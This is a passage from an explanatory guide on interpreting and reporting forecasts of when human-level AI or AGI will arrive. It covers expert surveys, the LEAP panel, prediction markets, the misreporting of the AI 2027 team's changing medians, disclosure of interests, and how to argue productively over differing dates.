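| 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Authors at 19,874 addresses, from the same six | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

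The survey invited only people who had recently published academic research, a narrower group than a headline about "AI experts" suggests. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in academic venues. Those researchers are also the ones who see unreleased systems.

A response rate of 10% or 15% distorts a survey's result only if the people who replied hold different views from those who didn't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organisers tried to prevent this by writing to every author whose address they could find, paying roughly 2,000 people $50 each, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Large mailings tend to get low response rates, and a similar survey of AI researchers by another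 team got only 4%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 study by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups replied at similar rates, but some skew remains. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply in 2023, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If more of them had replied, the headline date would have been somewhat earlier.

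Interviews with insiders have a much bigger selection problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a video series in which 12 current and former AI company employees discuss the dangers of AI. The nonprofit behind the series found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Such interviews can show what an insider thinks and why, but not how many insiders agree.

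### How thousands of answers become one year

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, name the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that it will arrive by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves and published the year in which the average crosses 50%.

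Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 20% and 5%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline year, but three of the five think HLMI will probably not exist by then. It would therefore be false to report that "most AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047", but accurate to report that "researchers' forecasts average out at a 50% chance by 2047".

The gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent a respondent's view that machines may never do everything.

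The two ways of asking give very different results. In 2023, forecasts from people who named years reached a 50% probability after 17 years, in about 2040. Forecasts from people who gave probabilities for fixed dates reached it after 34 years, in about 2057. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the wording must account for nearly all of this gap. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. A journalist who compares the combined date, 2047, with a survey that asked only for years could mistake the effect of the wording for disagreement between the respondents.

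In their chart, the shaded band around the average is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because almost four times as many people replied, which makes the estimate of the average more precise. Readers could mistake this for growing agreement among researchers, but individual forecasts still varied widely.

### The 69 years between 2047 and 2116

The median date for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the median for HLMI in each of the first three surveys, and 56 years later in the fourth. This gap is strange because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close together.

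Grace and colleagues do not know why. The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question does not. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about the hardest cases first may lead them to give a later date. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although both questions are only about when the machines could do the work.

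The 2116 date is also less reliable than the 2047 one. Only 774 people answered the FAOL question in 2023, compared with 1,714 for HLMI. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates usually went no further than 2073, 50 years ahead, so their probabilities for later years came from the fitted curve.

A newspaper can therefore print "AI could outdo humans at everything by 2047" or "Full automation a century away" and cite the same survey for both. In a 2025 recalculation, Tom Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He advises quoting two points like these, so that readers see a 55-year range instead of one date. AI Impacts announced his work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, along with open code for trying other methods.

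Pooling the questions does not fully explain his lower figure. In 2047, the published HLMI curve is at 50% and the FAOL curve is above 10%, so a simple average of the two would be over 30%. The method of combining individual answers must also matter. In the example with five researchers, reporting the middle answer instead of the average would lower the chance from 50% to 40%.

Adamczewski's version is the better headline because it doesn't depend on which question the journalist picks. But some respondents may have had two different events in mind, and then the pooled figure describes neither. An article with enough space should give both questions and their dates.

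### An old survey in the news

Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. By February 2026, the best model's time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to about 12 hours. The respondents may have changed their minds since answering, so nobody has evidence for the claim that "AI researchers now expect HLMI by 2042."

Portfolio gives the date of the fieldwork and warns that the data are old. It also reports that researchers' time horizon for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years, which is correct but easy to misread. The forecast date moved by 19 years, from 2061 in the 2016 forecast to 2042 in the 2024 one. The other eight years of the 27-year drop are the time that passed between the two forecasts.

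Most of that movement came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the HLMI date became 13 years earlier. The surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. Over the same year, the dates for those tasks became only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them became later. Respondents apparently became much more optimistic about AI in general without changing their minds much about what it would soon be able to do. A story about the 13-year change should mention the tasks too.

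### What LEAP's 2050 means

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among LEAP's experts, and the general public answers many of the same questions.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Without that assumption, their forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%, and about a 60% chance by 2065, rather than 75%.

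"Experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out the definition and the condition. A fair version is "Experts on one panel give AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, if AGI means a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all office work".

AI Impacts asked about HLMI, which is a harder target than LEAP's because it includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents reach even odds in 2042 and LEAP's experts only in the late 2050s, although LEAP's experts answered over a year later and had seen much better AI. The two surveys asked different people in different ways, and those differences affected the dates more than the definitions did. Combining the results into a single range of "experts' dates for AGI" would therefore be misleading.

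A report also has to name the group within LEAP that gave the date, because a journalist who cites only "a LEAP survey" could choose any group's date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### How the institute misreported its own question

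Even the people who run a survey can describe it wrongly. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in 2025, one question presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels, compress years of research into days or weeks, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cancer cures by itself. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

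Panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario came closest to reality. A forecaster who is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios might expect 77% of the panel to choose "moderate" and 23% to choose "rapid". She would then answer 23% for the rapid scenario, although she is sure that it will not fully come true.

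The words "came closest" cause a separate problem, because they require every possible future to be matched to one of the three scenarios. Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes has to put that expectation under "slow", and readers will then think she expects more progress than she does.

Critics on an online forum pointed this out, including titotal, who had also criticised the *AI 2027* model. An institute staff member agreed that the figures needed the qualification and promised to revise the report. *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario matches best. One of the panel's forecasters admitted that he too had misdescribed the question.

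Another commenter thought the original wording only slightly inaccurate, and he could be right about the size of the error. If the whole panel were sure to agree in 2030 about which scenario had come true, the expected share and the probability would be the same number. But the panel is likely to split, because the scenarios combine many separate achievements and some will probably arrive without the others. So the institute was right to change the wording. LEAP's later question about AGI avoids this particular problem because it asks about a majority verdict, which is a yes-or-no outcome.

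### What crowds and markets add

Surveys are slow. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest results, while a Metaculus user can change a forecast the day a new model comes out. Because the wording of the question stays fixed, a crowd forecast is most useful for seeing how opinion changes over time. The definition of AGI stayed the same when the estimate for "weakly general AI" slipped from October 2027 to August 2028, so the slip reflected a change in users' expectations.

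A change in a crowd forecast is easier to interpret than the forecast date itself. As long as the same kinds of people stay on the forecasting site, any bias in their views affects the date more than whether it moves earlier or later. A report should give the exact question, the day the estimate was read, and the earlier estimate on the same question, all of which are missing from "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2028."

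Market prices have the advantage that traders lose money if they are wrong, but this incentive works badly for distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI by the end of 2030. At the start of 2027, a trader is certain this won't happen, but "yes" costs 5 cents. She can buy "no" for 95 cents and collect $1 four years later, a return of 1.3% a year. If a savings account pays more, she has no reason to bet, and the price stays at 5 cents although she thinks the true chance is zero. Even if "yes" cost 10 cents, she would earn only 2.7% a year. Unless the market pays interest on the money it holds, a low price on a distant event is weak evidence that traders think the event possible. The same problem affects prices close to $1.

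Prices in the middle of the range suffer less from this.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers an AI Impacts survey question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The researchers who answered that question in December 2024 gave a median of 10%, the same figure as in Kauk's title. A careless headline could present this match as independent confirmation of the researchers' estimate by hundreds of AIs.

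Kauk himself says the models' answers "are not independent judgments", because they probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Asking another 241 models would therefore add almost no information.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a group of forecasts is worth, if all of them are equally accurate and equally related:

equivalent number of independent forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

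Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If r is 0.5, 241 forecasts are worth about two independent ones. If r is 0.1, they are still worth fewer than ten. Nobody has measured r for AGI forecasts, but even a little copying can make a large group of forecasts much less informative.

People who forecast AGI copy each other too, usually for sensible reasons. In a history of his forecasts, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recalls that his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. A journalist who then interviewed Lifland and those people would have found their forecasts closer together than before, without any of them having learned anything new about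 AI.

Reading other people's forecasts can still improve a forecaster's own. Someone who learns of a good argument should use it, and a group that has debated a question may be more accurate than one that hasn't. But it is a mistake to count the same argument several times. If a survey respondent, a Metaculus user and a company head all moved their dates because of the same METR chart, the three new dates reflect one piece of evidence. A reporter can check for this by asking each of them what changed their mind. If one cites the chart and another cites how much work AI now does in her laboratory, their agreement is stronger evidence.

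### How 2027 became 2034

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows how several of these errors can combine. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which he and Lifland use to mean TED-AI, was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland later explained that moving a nearly finished story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. The team still considered 2027 the most likely single year, so they kept it in the story and the title.

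At the end of 2025 the group released a new forecasting model and a website where visitors could change the settings and see how the dates moved. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had changed its mind. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror offered to reveal "exactly how long is left".

AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorts the mistakes by publication. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror wrongly implied that the authors had once been confident that some AI milestone would arrive in 2027. "Delays" is the wrong word for a change in a probability, because it suggests that a scheduled event has been postponed.

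The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also compared the old modal year with a different kind of figure from the new model. This can make a forecast seem to change when it hasn't. The invented forecaster in the earlier table had a modal year of 2028 and a median of September 2031. A newspaper that printed the mode one year and the median the next would report a delay of more than three years, although she had not changed her forecast.

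The new figure was one of the website's default dates, which came from setting every uncertain input to its median value and running the model once, so it was not a median in the usual sense. Suppose AGI requires both better chips and better algorithms, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2030. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives 2030. But the chance that both are ready by then is only 25%, so the true median is later. In other models, the true median can be earlier than the date from a single run. To find the median, the modellers have to run the model many times with different inputs and find the date by which half of the runs have reached AGI.

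The same four newspapers also presented the website's dates as Kokotajlo's view. The default settings were those of Lifland, who expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| The change as later misreported for Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

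The first two rows treat a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as Lifland does in his chart. The comparison is still imperfect, because the source for Kokotajlo's 2028 date calls the event an "intelligence explosion". Both men had moved their dates later, so the newspapers were right about the direction, but they exaggerated the amount and hid how uncertain the forecasts were.

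The AI Futures Project shares some of the blame. It put its modal year in the title of *AI 2027*, and most people would know the work only by that title. The group concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year "very prominently", so a journalist looking for two figures of the same kind would have struggled to find them. The website stated in its top left corner that the default settings were Lifland's, so the newspapers could have avoided that mistake. But Kokotajlo was the group's best-known member, and many visitors would have assumed that the dates were his. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. It also found that readers other than the journalists had trouble following how its views had changed, which suggests that the presentation was confusing.

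Misreporting continued after the correction. In October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article later gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which is a different event. The 2034 date probably came from the website's default settings. Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI in January was December 2030.

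By October the story was also wrong about the direction of change. In the spring, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Voss presented a nine-month-old change as Kokotajlo's current thinking, so readers would have concluded that Kokotajlo was moving his forecast later when he had recently moved it earlier.

### Checks before publishing a date

Five checks would have caught all of these mistakes. Suppose an editor receives this draft headline about the latest AI Impacts survey: "AI will replace all workers by 2042, experts now say, five years sooner than they thought".

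| Check | Problem in the draft | What the survey supports |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Replace all workers" describes adoption | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply |
| Statistic | "Will" implies certainty | The average forecast reaches 50% in 2042 |
| Condition | Missing | Science continues without major disruption |
| Date of the statement | "Now" | December 2024 |
| Earlier figure of the same kind | None: "five years sooner" is right | 2047, from the same question in 2023 |

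The last check is easy to fail by accident. If the reporter had compared 2042 with the 2116 for full automation, the draft would have announced a leap of 74 years. The corrected version is longer, but it still fits into two sentences:

In December 2024, AI researchers' forecasts averaged a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, if nothing seriously disrupts science. A year earlier, the average answer to the same question was 2047.

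In an interview, the journalist can make the same checks by asking the forecaster. Asking Demis Hassabis "Do you think that's more likely than not?" would have settled whether he expected AGI within two to three years or only thought it possible. If he had declined to answer, the journalist could have reported that he gave no probability, which readers also need to know.

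## Disclose interests and consider what publishing a date does

In a May 2025 speech about the EU budget, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, argued for a budget that could respond faster. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that it now expected this "already next year". Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes the passage.

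The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence. About three months later, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people. Three were Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who run Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal.

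More than 70 scientists then asked von der Leyen to retract the statement (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). In their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they object that she relied on the three company heads, and they call the heads' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The company heads do profit when people expect AGI soon, since such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment (Fortune, 2025). But this objection is much weaker against Bengio, and it doesn't show that any of the four was wrong.

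Company heads are not the only forecasters with something to gain.

| Forecaster | What they may gain | Likely effect on the stated date |
|---|---|---|
| Company head or employee | Investment, recruits, a higher share price | Earlier for investors, perhaps later for regulators |
| Research group | Grants and attention | Earlier, if funders pay for urgent work |
| Campaigner | Support for immediate action | Earlier |
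| Critic | A reputation for scepticism, and an audience for it | Later |

A forecaster of any kind may also want to protect a date she has already published.

### An interest is a reason to check

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and the head of a company then says that it will. She thinks there is a 90% chance he would say this if it were true, and a 60% chance he would say it if it were false, because it helps him raise money. His statement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if it is true, so her odds should rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or a probability of 27%. If the same statement came from a researcher with nothing to gain, who had a 90% chance of saying it if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, her probability should rise to 69%.

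So the company head's interest makes his forecast weaker evidence for an early date, but it isn't evidence for a late one. His interest matters less if he publishes test results that other people can repeat.

One way to check for bias is to ask people with different interests the same question. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Viswanathan, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of AI companies with academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the American public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year. This suggests working for an AI company does not greatly distort forecasts about the economy. It is much weaker evidence about company heads, who give their dates in public with investors listening.

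### What a disclosure should contain

Disclosing an employer or a funder is often not enough. Sarma and colleagues describe the case of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test. Disclosing only the funding would have left out OpenAI's access, which was the more serious problem.

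A disclosure should therefore cover money, access to private data, and anyone's power to edit or block publication. It should also mention public positions the forecaster would find it embarrassing to abandon, and any effect she hopes the forecast will have. An employee of an AI company might write:

> I work for an AI company and own shares in it worth about two years' salary. The company gave me unpublished test results and removed one chart before publication. I have argued since 2024 that AGI will arrive before 2030, and I hope this forecast will persuade governments to prepare.

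A critic can be just as specific by writing, "I have written two books arguing that language models will not lead to AGI, and I earn part of my income from talks on the subject."

RAND discloses that it paid for its study of AGI forecasting with operating income and philanthropic gifts, says donors did not influence the findings, and refers readers to a list of donors on its website. The disclosure would be more useful if the study itself named any large donor with a known position on AI.

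### Say whose opinion the number represents

Even a forecaster with no financial interest may be repeating somebody else's date. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) defines a person's "independent impression" as what she would believe if she gave no weight to other people's opinions. It can include their arguments, if she knows and accepts them, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Her all-things-considered forecast also gives weight to the fact that they hold it.

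Readers who can't tell whether a forecast rests on the forecaster's own evidence or repeats someone else's view may count the same opinion several times. Suppose a reader thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2035, and three people each tell her the odds are 2 to 1 in favour. If all three also started from even odds and each found separate evidence, she should multiply their odds to get 8 to 1, or 89%. If two of them were only repeating the third, she should arrive at 2 to 1, or 67%.

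Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that this was happening on a large scale, and that everything his community knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. In a comment on the post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain level of ability, because smart people they trusted believed it. He talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others, and the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis. Hassabis was proved right about a year later. It made sense to trust him, but the dozen forecasts added no evidence beyond his own.

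Clarke then asked 91 users of two online forums whose views on timelines they relied on most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the most common answers were themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Such wide reliance on Cotra partly supports his suspicion, but the answers also suggest that many people had views of their own. The respondents were volunteers, however, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because it sounds better. Cotra has since said that she now relies heavily on engineers at METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, so a person who trusts both her and them may be counting one opinion twice.

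Deferring can be hard to notice. Another commenter pointed out that a listener may think a technical argument persuaded her when she just trusted the person making it. She can test this by imagining a stranger making the same argument.

Clarke suggests that anyone without a view of her own should name the person she relies on, with wording such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines". A forecaster with her own view can give both the figure from her own reasoning and her final figure after considering other forecasters' opinions. For the invented forecaster, these were a 44% and a 40% chance of the Automated Coder by July 2030. A minister who can consult only one forecaster should use the 40%, because it draws on more information. A journalist averaging several forecasts should use the 44%, because the average will already include the other forecasters' opinions.

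### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a date can also affect when the event happens. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip was doubling at a steady rate. Sarma and colleagues describe how it became a target when the American semiconductor industry's association used it as the baseline for a technology roadmap in 1994. The roadmap let companies, investors and governments plan research around the same schedule. Moore himself called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace.

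The roadmap is good evidence that the forecast shaped people's plans. It is less clear how much the forecast sped up progress, since nobody can observe the same industry without it. AGI is also a vaguer target, because an AI company that believes in "AGI by 2029" has no specification like the one chip companies had for the next generation of chips.

Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent and signal that regulation is urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. These effects are plausible, but the study does not measure them. A rise in investment after a forecast would not show that the forecast caused it, because better AI products could have caused both. The claim that early dates speed up a race between companies has the same weakness. Moore explains how this could happen, but competitors would react to each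 other's products even if nobody published a date.

There is better evidence that early dates reach governments. Von der Leyen used one to argue for a more flexible budget. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, add that a Commission plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also criticise the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years. But a government could want more data centres for the AI that already exists, so there is stronger evidence that early dates changed what officials say than that they changed what the EU spends.

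Some forecasters intend to have this influence. In May 2026 Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". "Singularity" is usually associated with runaway technological change. He later said he had used "a little bit provocative" terms partly to get governments, economists and the public to prepare, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He also told Semafor that he had wanted to be "authentic" about what he thought (*Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*).

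These explanations are compatible, because people can choose dramatic words for something they believe. Hassabis admitted to choosing his words for effect, but nothing in either interview suggests that he adjusted his date, around 2030 or possibly 2029, for the same reason. He has shortened his forecast quickly, though, from five to ten years in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, to two to three years by October 2026. An interviewer could ask him whether he would give the same date in private.

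A warning may also prevent the event it predicts. If a forecast of AGI by 2029 persuades governments to stop large training runs, AGI may not arrive by then, and the forecast will look wrong because people listened to it. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two probabilities, such as "50% by 2029 if governments do nothing new, and 35% given the response I expect".

### An experiment with three arrival dates

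Many people who warn about AI assume that the public will worry more, and demand more from governments, if it thinks AI will arrive soon. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, or to a control group that read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about their worries and the policies they supported.

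The earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job loss, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The study's abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), adds that the three groups who read a date were, taken together, more concerned about technological unemployment, but their policy preferences did not change.

Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers suggest that people may have found that date more credible. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that this worry was about losing a job within the next decade, which makes the result stranger, since 2060 was 36 years away. The result could be due to chance, because three dates and the four outcomes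 in the abstract make twelve comparisons. If no date had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46% without a correction for multiple tests.

The main finding, that earlier dates made little difference, is more convincing. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, but would probably have found one large enough to matter politically.

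But it tested one short text about jobs, and many people in 2024 had seen much weaker AI than they have now. People who hear about early dates for years from sources they trust may react differently. The ministers and economists Hassabis was trying to reach may too.

### Whether missed dates cost credibility

Another common worry is that the public will stop listening to warnings about AI if early dates pass and nothing happens. In the online discussion of Ord's essay for Forethought, one reader predicted that if 2027 passed uneventfully, many people would conclude that *AI 2027* had always been wrong, and miss its point. He said he would have set the scenario between 2028 and 2030. Another reader replied that it could be just as prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

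Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in the same discussion that he had given some weight to telling people that things "could get crazy very soon", though he wasn't sure this had affected the choice of year. He said that how well the title would spread had not been an explicit consideration. *AI 2027* could have included this useful information from the start.

The evidence for a loss of credibility is weak. The Guardian article that AI Futures Project objected to in January 2026 announced a delay about a year before 2027 began. This shows that journalists may treat a likely year as a promise, but nobody measured whether readers trusted the group less afterwards. Researchers could show people a forecaster's missed date, worded for some as "AGI in 2027" and for others as "a 20% chance of AGI in 2027", and ask how much they trust her next forecast. Even if her probability was exactly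 right, the first wording would look wrong four times out of five. Until someone runs such a test, the possible loss of credibility is a good reason to publish the probability, but not to name a later year than the evidence supports.

### Whether timeline talk is a distraction

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people spend far too much time on timelines. She believes the risk of an AI catastrophe has been clearly too high and too close for at least two years, so people should be working on solutions. Her solution is an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, which she would want whether AGI was two years away or ten. She argues that if every new forecast changes someone's plans, the plans were probably too fragile already. She has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and lose months looking for faster ones that were also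 worse. They treat the median forecast date as a deadline, as if work that finishes later were worthless. She also thinks dates frighten newcomers and invite quibbling.

Elmore's job gives her an interest in directing attention to her campaign, but her argument can be checked with numbers. The invented forecaster from the earlier table gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 36% by the end of 2029. Suppose one project delivers its results at the end of 2027, another delivers twice as much at the end of 2029, and neither is worth anything once AGI exists. Their expected values are 0.90 and 1.28 (2 × 0.64), so the slower project is better. If the 2027 figure doesn't change, the 2029 figure would have to rise from 36% to above 55% to reverse that. Most updates are much smaller than 19 points, which supports Elmore. But if the slower project delivered only 1.5 times as much as the faster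 one, a rise of just over 4 points would reverse the decision.

One reader agreed in a reply that people plan too much around a median year, but thought that better forecasts would still improve important decisions. The reader also pointed out that most people who could act, including those in governments, do not share Elmore's view of the risk, and that forecasts with an empirical basis had already helped to get their attention. Elmore answered that dates are a poor way to persuade either officials or the public, because they cause panic and lead people to argue about the forecast instead of the evidence behind it. The Menon and Zhang experiment gives some support to her claim about the public, but has no results about officials.

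Sarma and colleagues also want less attention on the date, but they advise governments to prepare for a range of futures rather than commit to one policy. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan in this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments would write contingency plans for early AGI, decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider, and keep investing in innovation whatever the expected date.

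This approach still needs forecasts, though they can be less accurate than those for a plan built around a single year. A government can't afford to prepare equally well for every future, so it has to decide how much to spend on each. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company heads expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. A ministry choosing between a two-year and a six-year programme therefore needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before each one finishes, and whether whoever supplies that estimate gains from the choice.

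## Argue productively with people who expect different dates

Two people can define AGI carefully, publish probabilities and disclose their interests, and still be 30 percentage points apart. Arguing may not make them agree, but it can show which evidence would bring them closer.

Suppose an AI researcher and an economist disagree about the office-work test from the section on naming the event, in which one AI system has to beat professionals in 18 of 20 occupations. They first agree on the written rules and a new deadline, the end of 2030. Each then writes down a probability before hearing the other's, so that neither adjusts their number out of politeness. The researcher writes 40% and the economist 10%.

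Next they look for a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one of these numbers. Each can look for one by completing the sentence "I would change my forecast a lot if I learned that…". The economist says she would change hers if AI could finish long projects without supervision. The researcher would change his if it still couldn't do so after another year of heavy spending. They turn this into a question that somebody can settle soon: by the end of 2027, will an independent tester find that AI agents complete at least half of a set of week-long office projects without help?

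| | Researcher | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI passes the office test by the end of 2030 | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that agents complete half the week-long projects by the end of 2027 | 50% | 20% |
| Forecast for the office test if they do | 60% | 42% |
| Forecast for the office test if they don't | 20% | 2% |

The numbers in each column have to be consistent. The economist's 10% is 0.2 × 42% plus 0.8 × 2%, and if her answers had not added up, she would have had to change one of them. Whatever happens in 2027, the gap between the two forecasts will shrink from 30 points to 18.

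When two people expect different dates, the answers to many questions that sound relevant would barely change either forecast. If both are 90% sure that AI will soon get near-perfect scores on today's exams, they would learn little from seeing such a score. A question about next year's AI investment is also no use if neither person would revise their forecast after learning the answer.

They then record everything, with the date and the name of whoever will judge the result. Otherwise the economist may later remember her 10% as "I always said it could happen". The record also helps other people decide whom to believe. The researcher gave the 2027 result a 50% chance and the economist gave it 20%. If it happens, a reader who had trusted them equally should favour the researcher's view by 5 to 2. If it doesn't, the reader should favour the economist's by 8 to 5. Those odds are weak, so recording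 forecasts on several questions helps.

### The joint essay of November 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, from the *AI 2027* team, expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to spread gradually, as those of electricity did. In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre, where participants looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

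Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was also there, drafted an essay about what they agreed on, and both sides rewrote it until it represented their views. The published essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points of agreement. Because people had meant different things by "strong AGI", the authors first define it as AI that can learn, adapt, coordinate and work alone at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper.

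With this definition, both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to other tasks. They also accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

They still disagree about how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models bigger. They think AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, and considers it more likely than not that this will happen within a decade. The two sides also disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about real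 work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that the gap between benchmarks and work is important, but considers it smaller than they do.

The two sides agree on several policies that don't depend on an arrival date. Both want independent audits of the most advanced AI, better protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, although only one side thinks it could happen soon.

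### Which of its predictions can be checked

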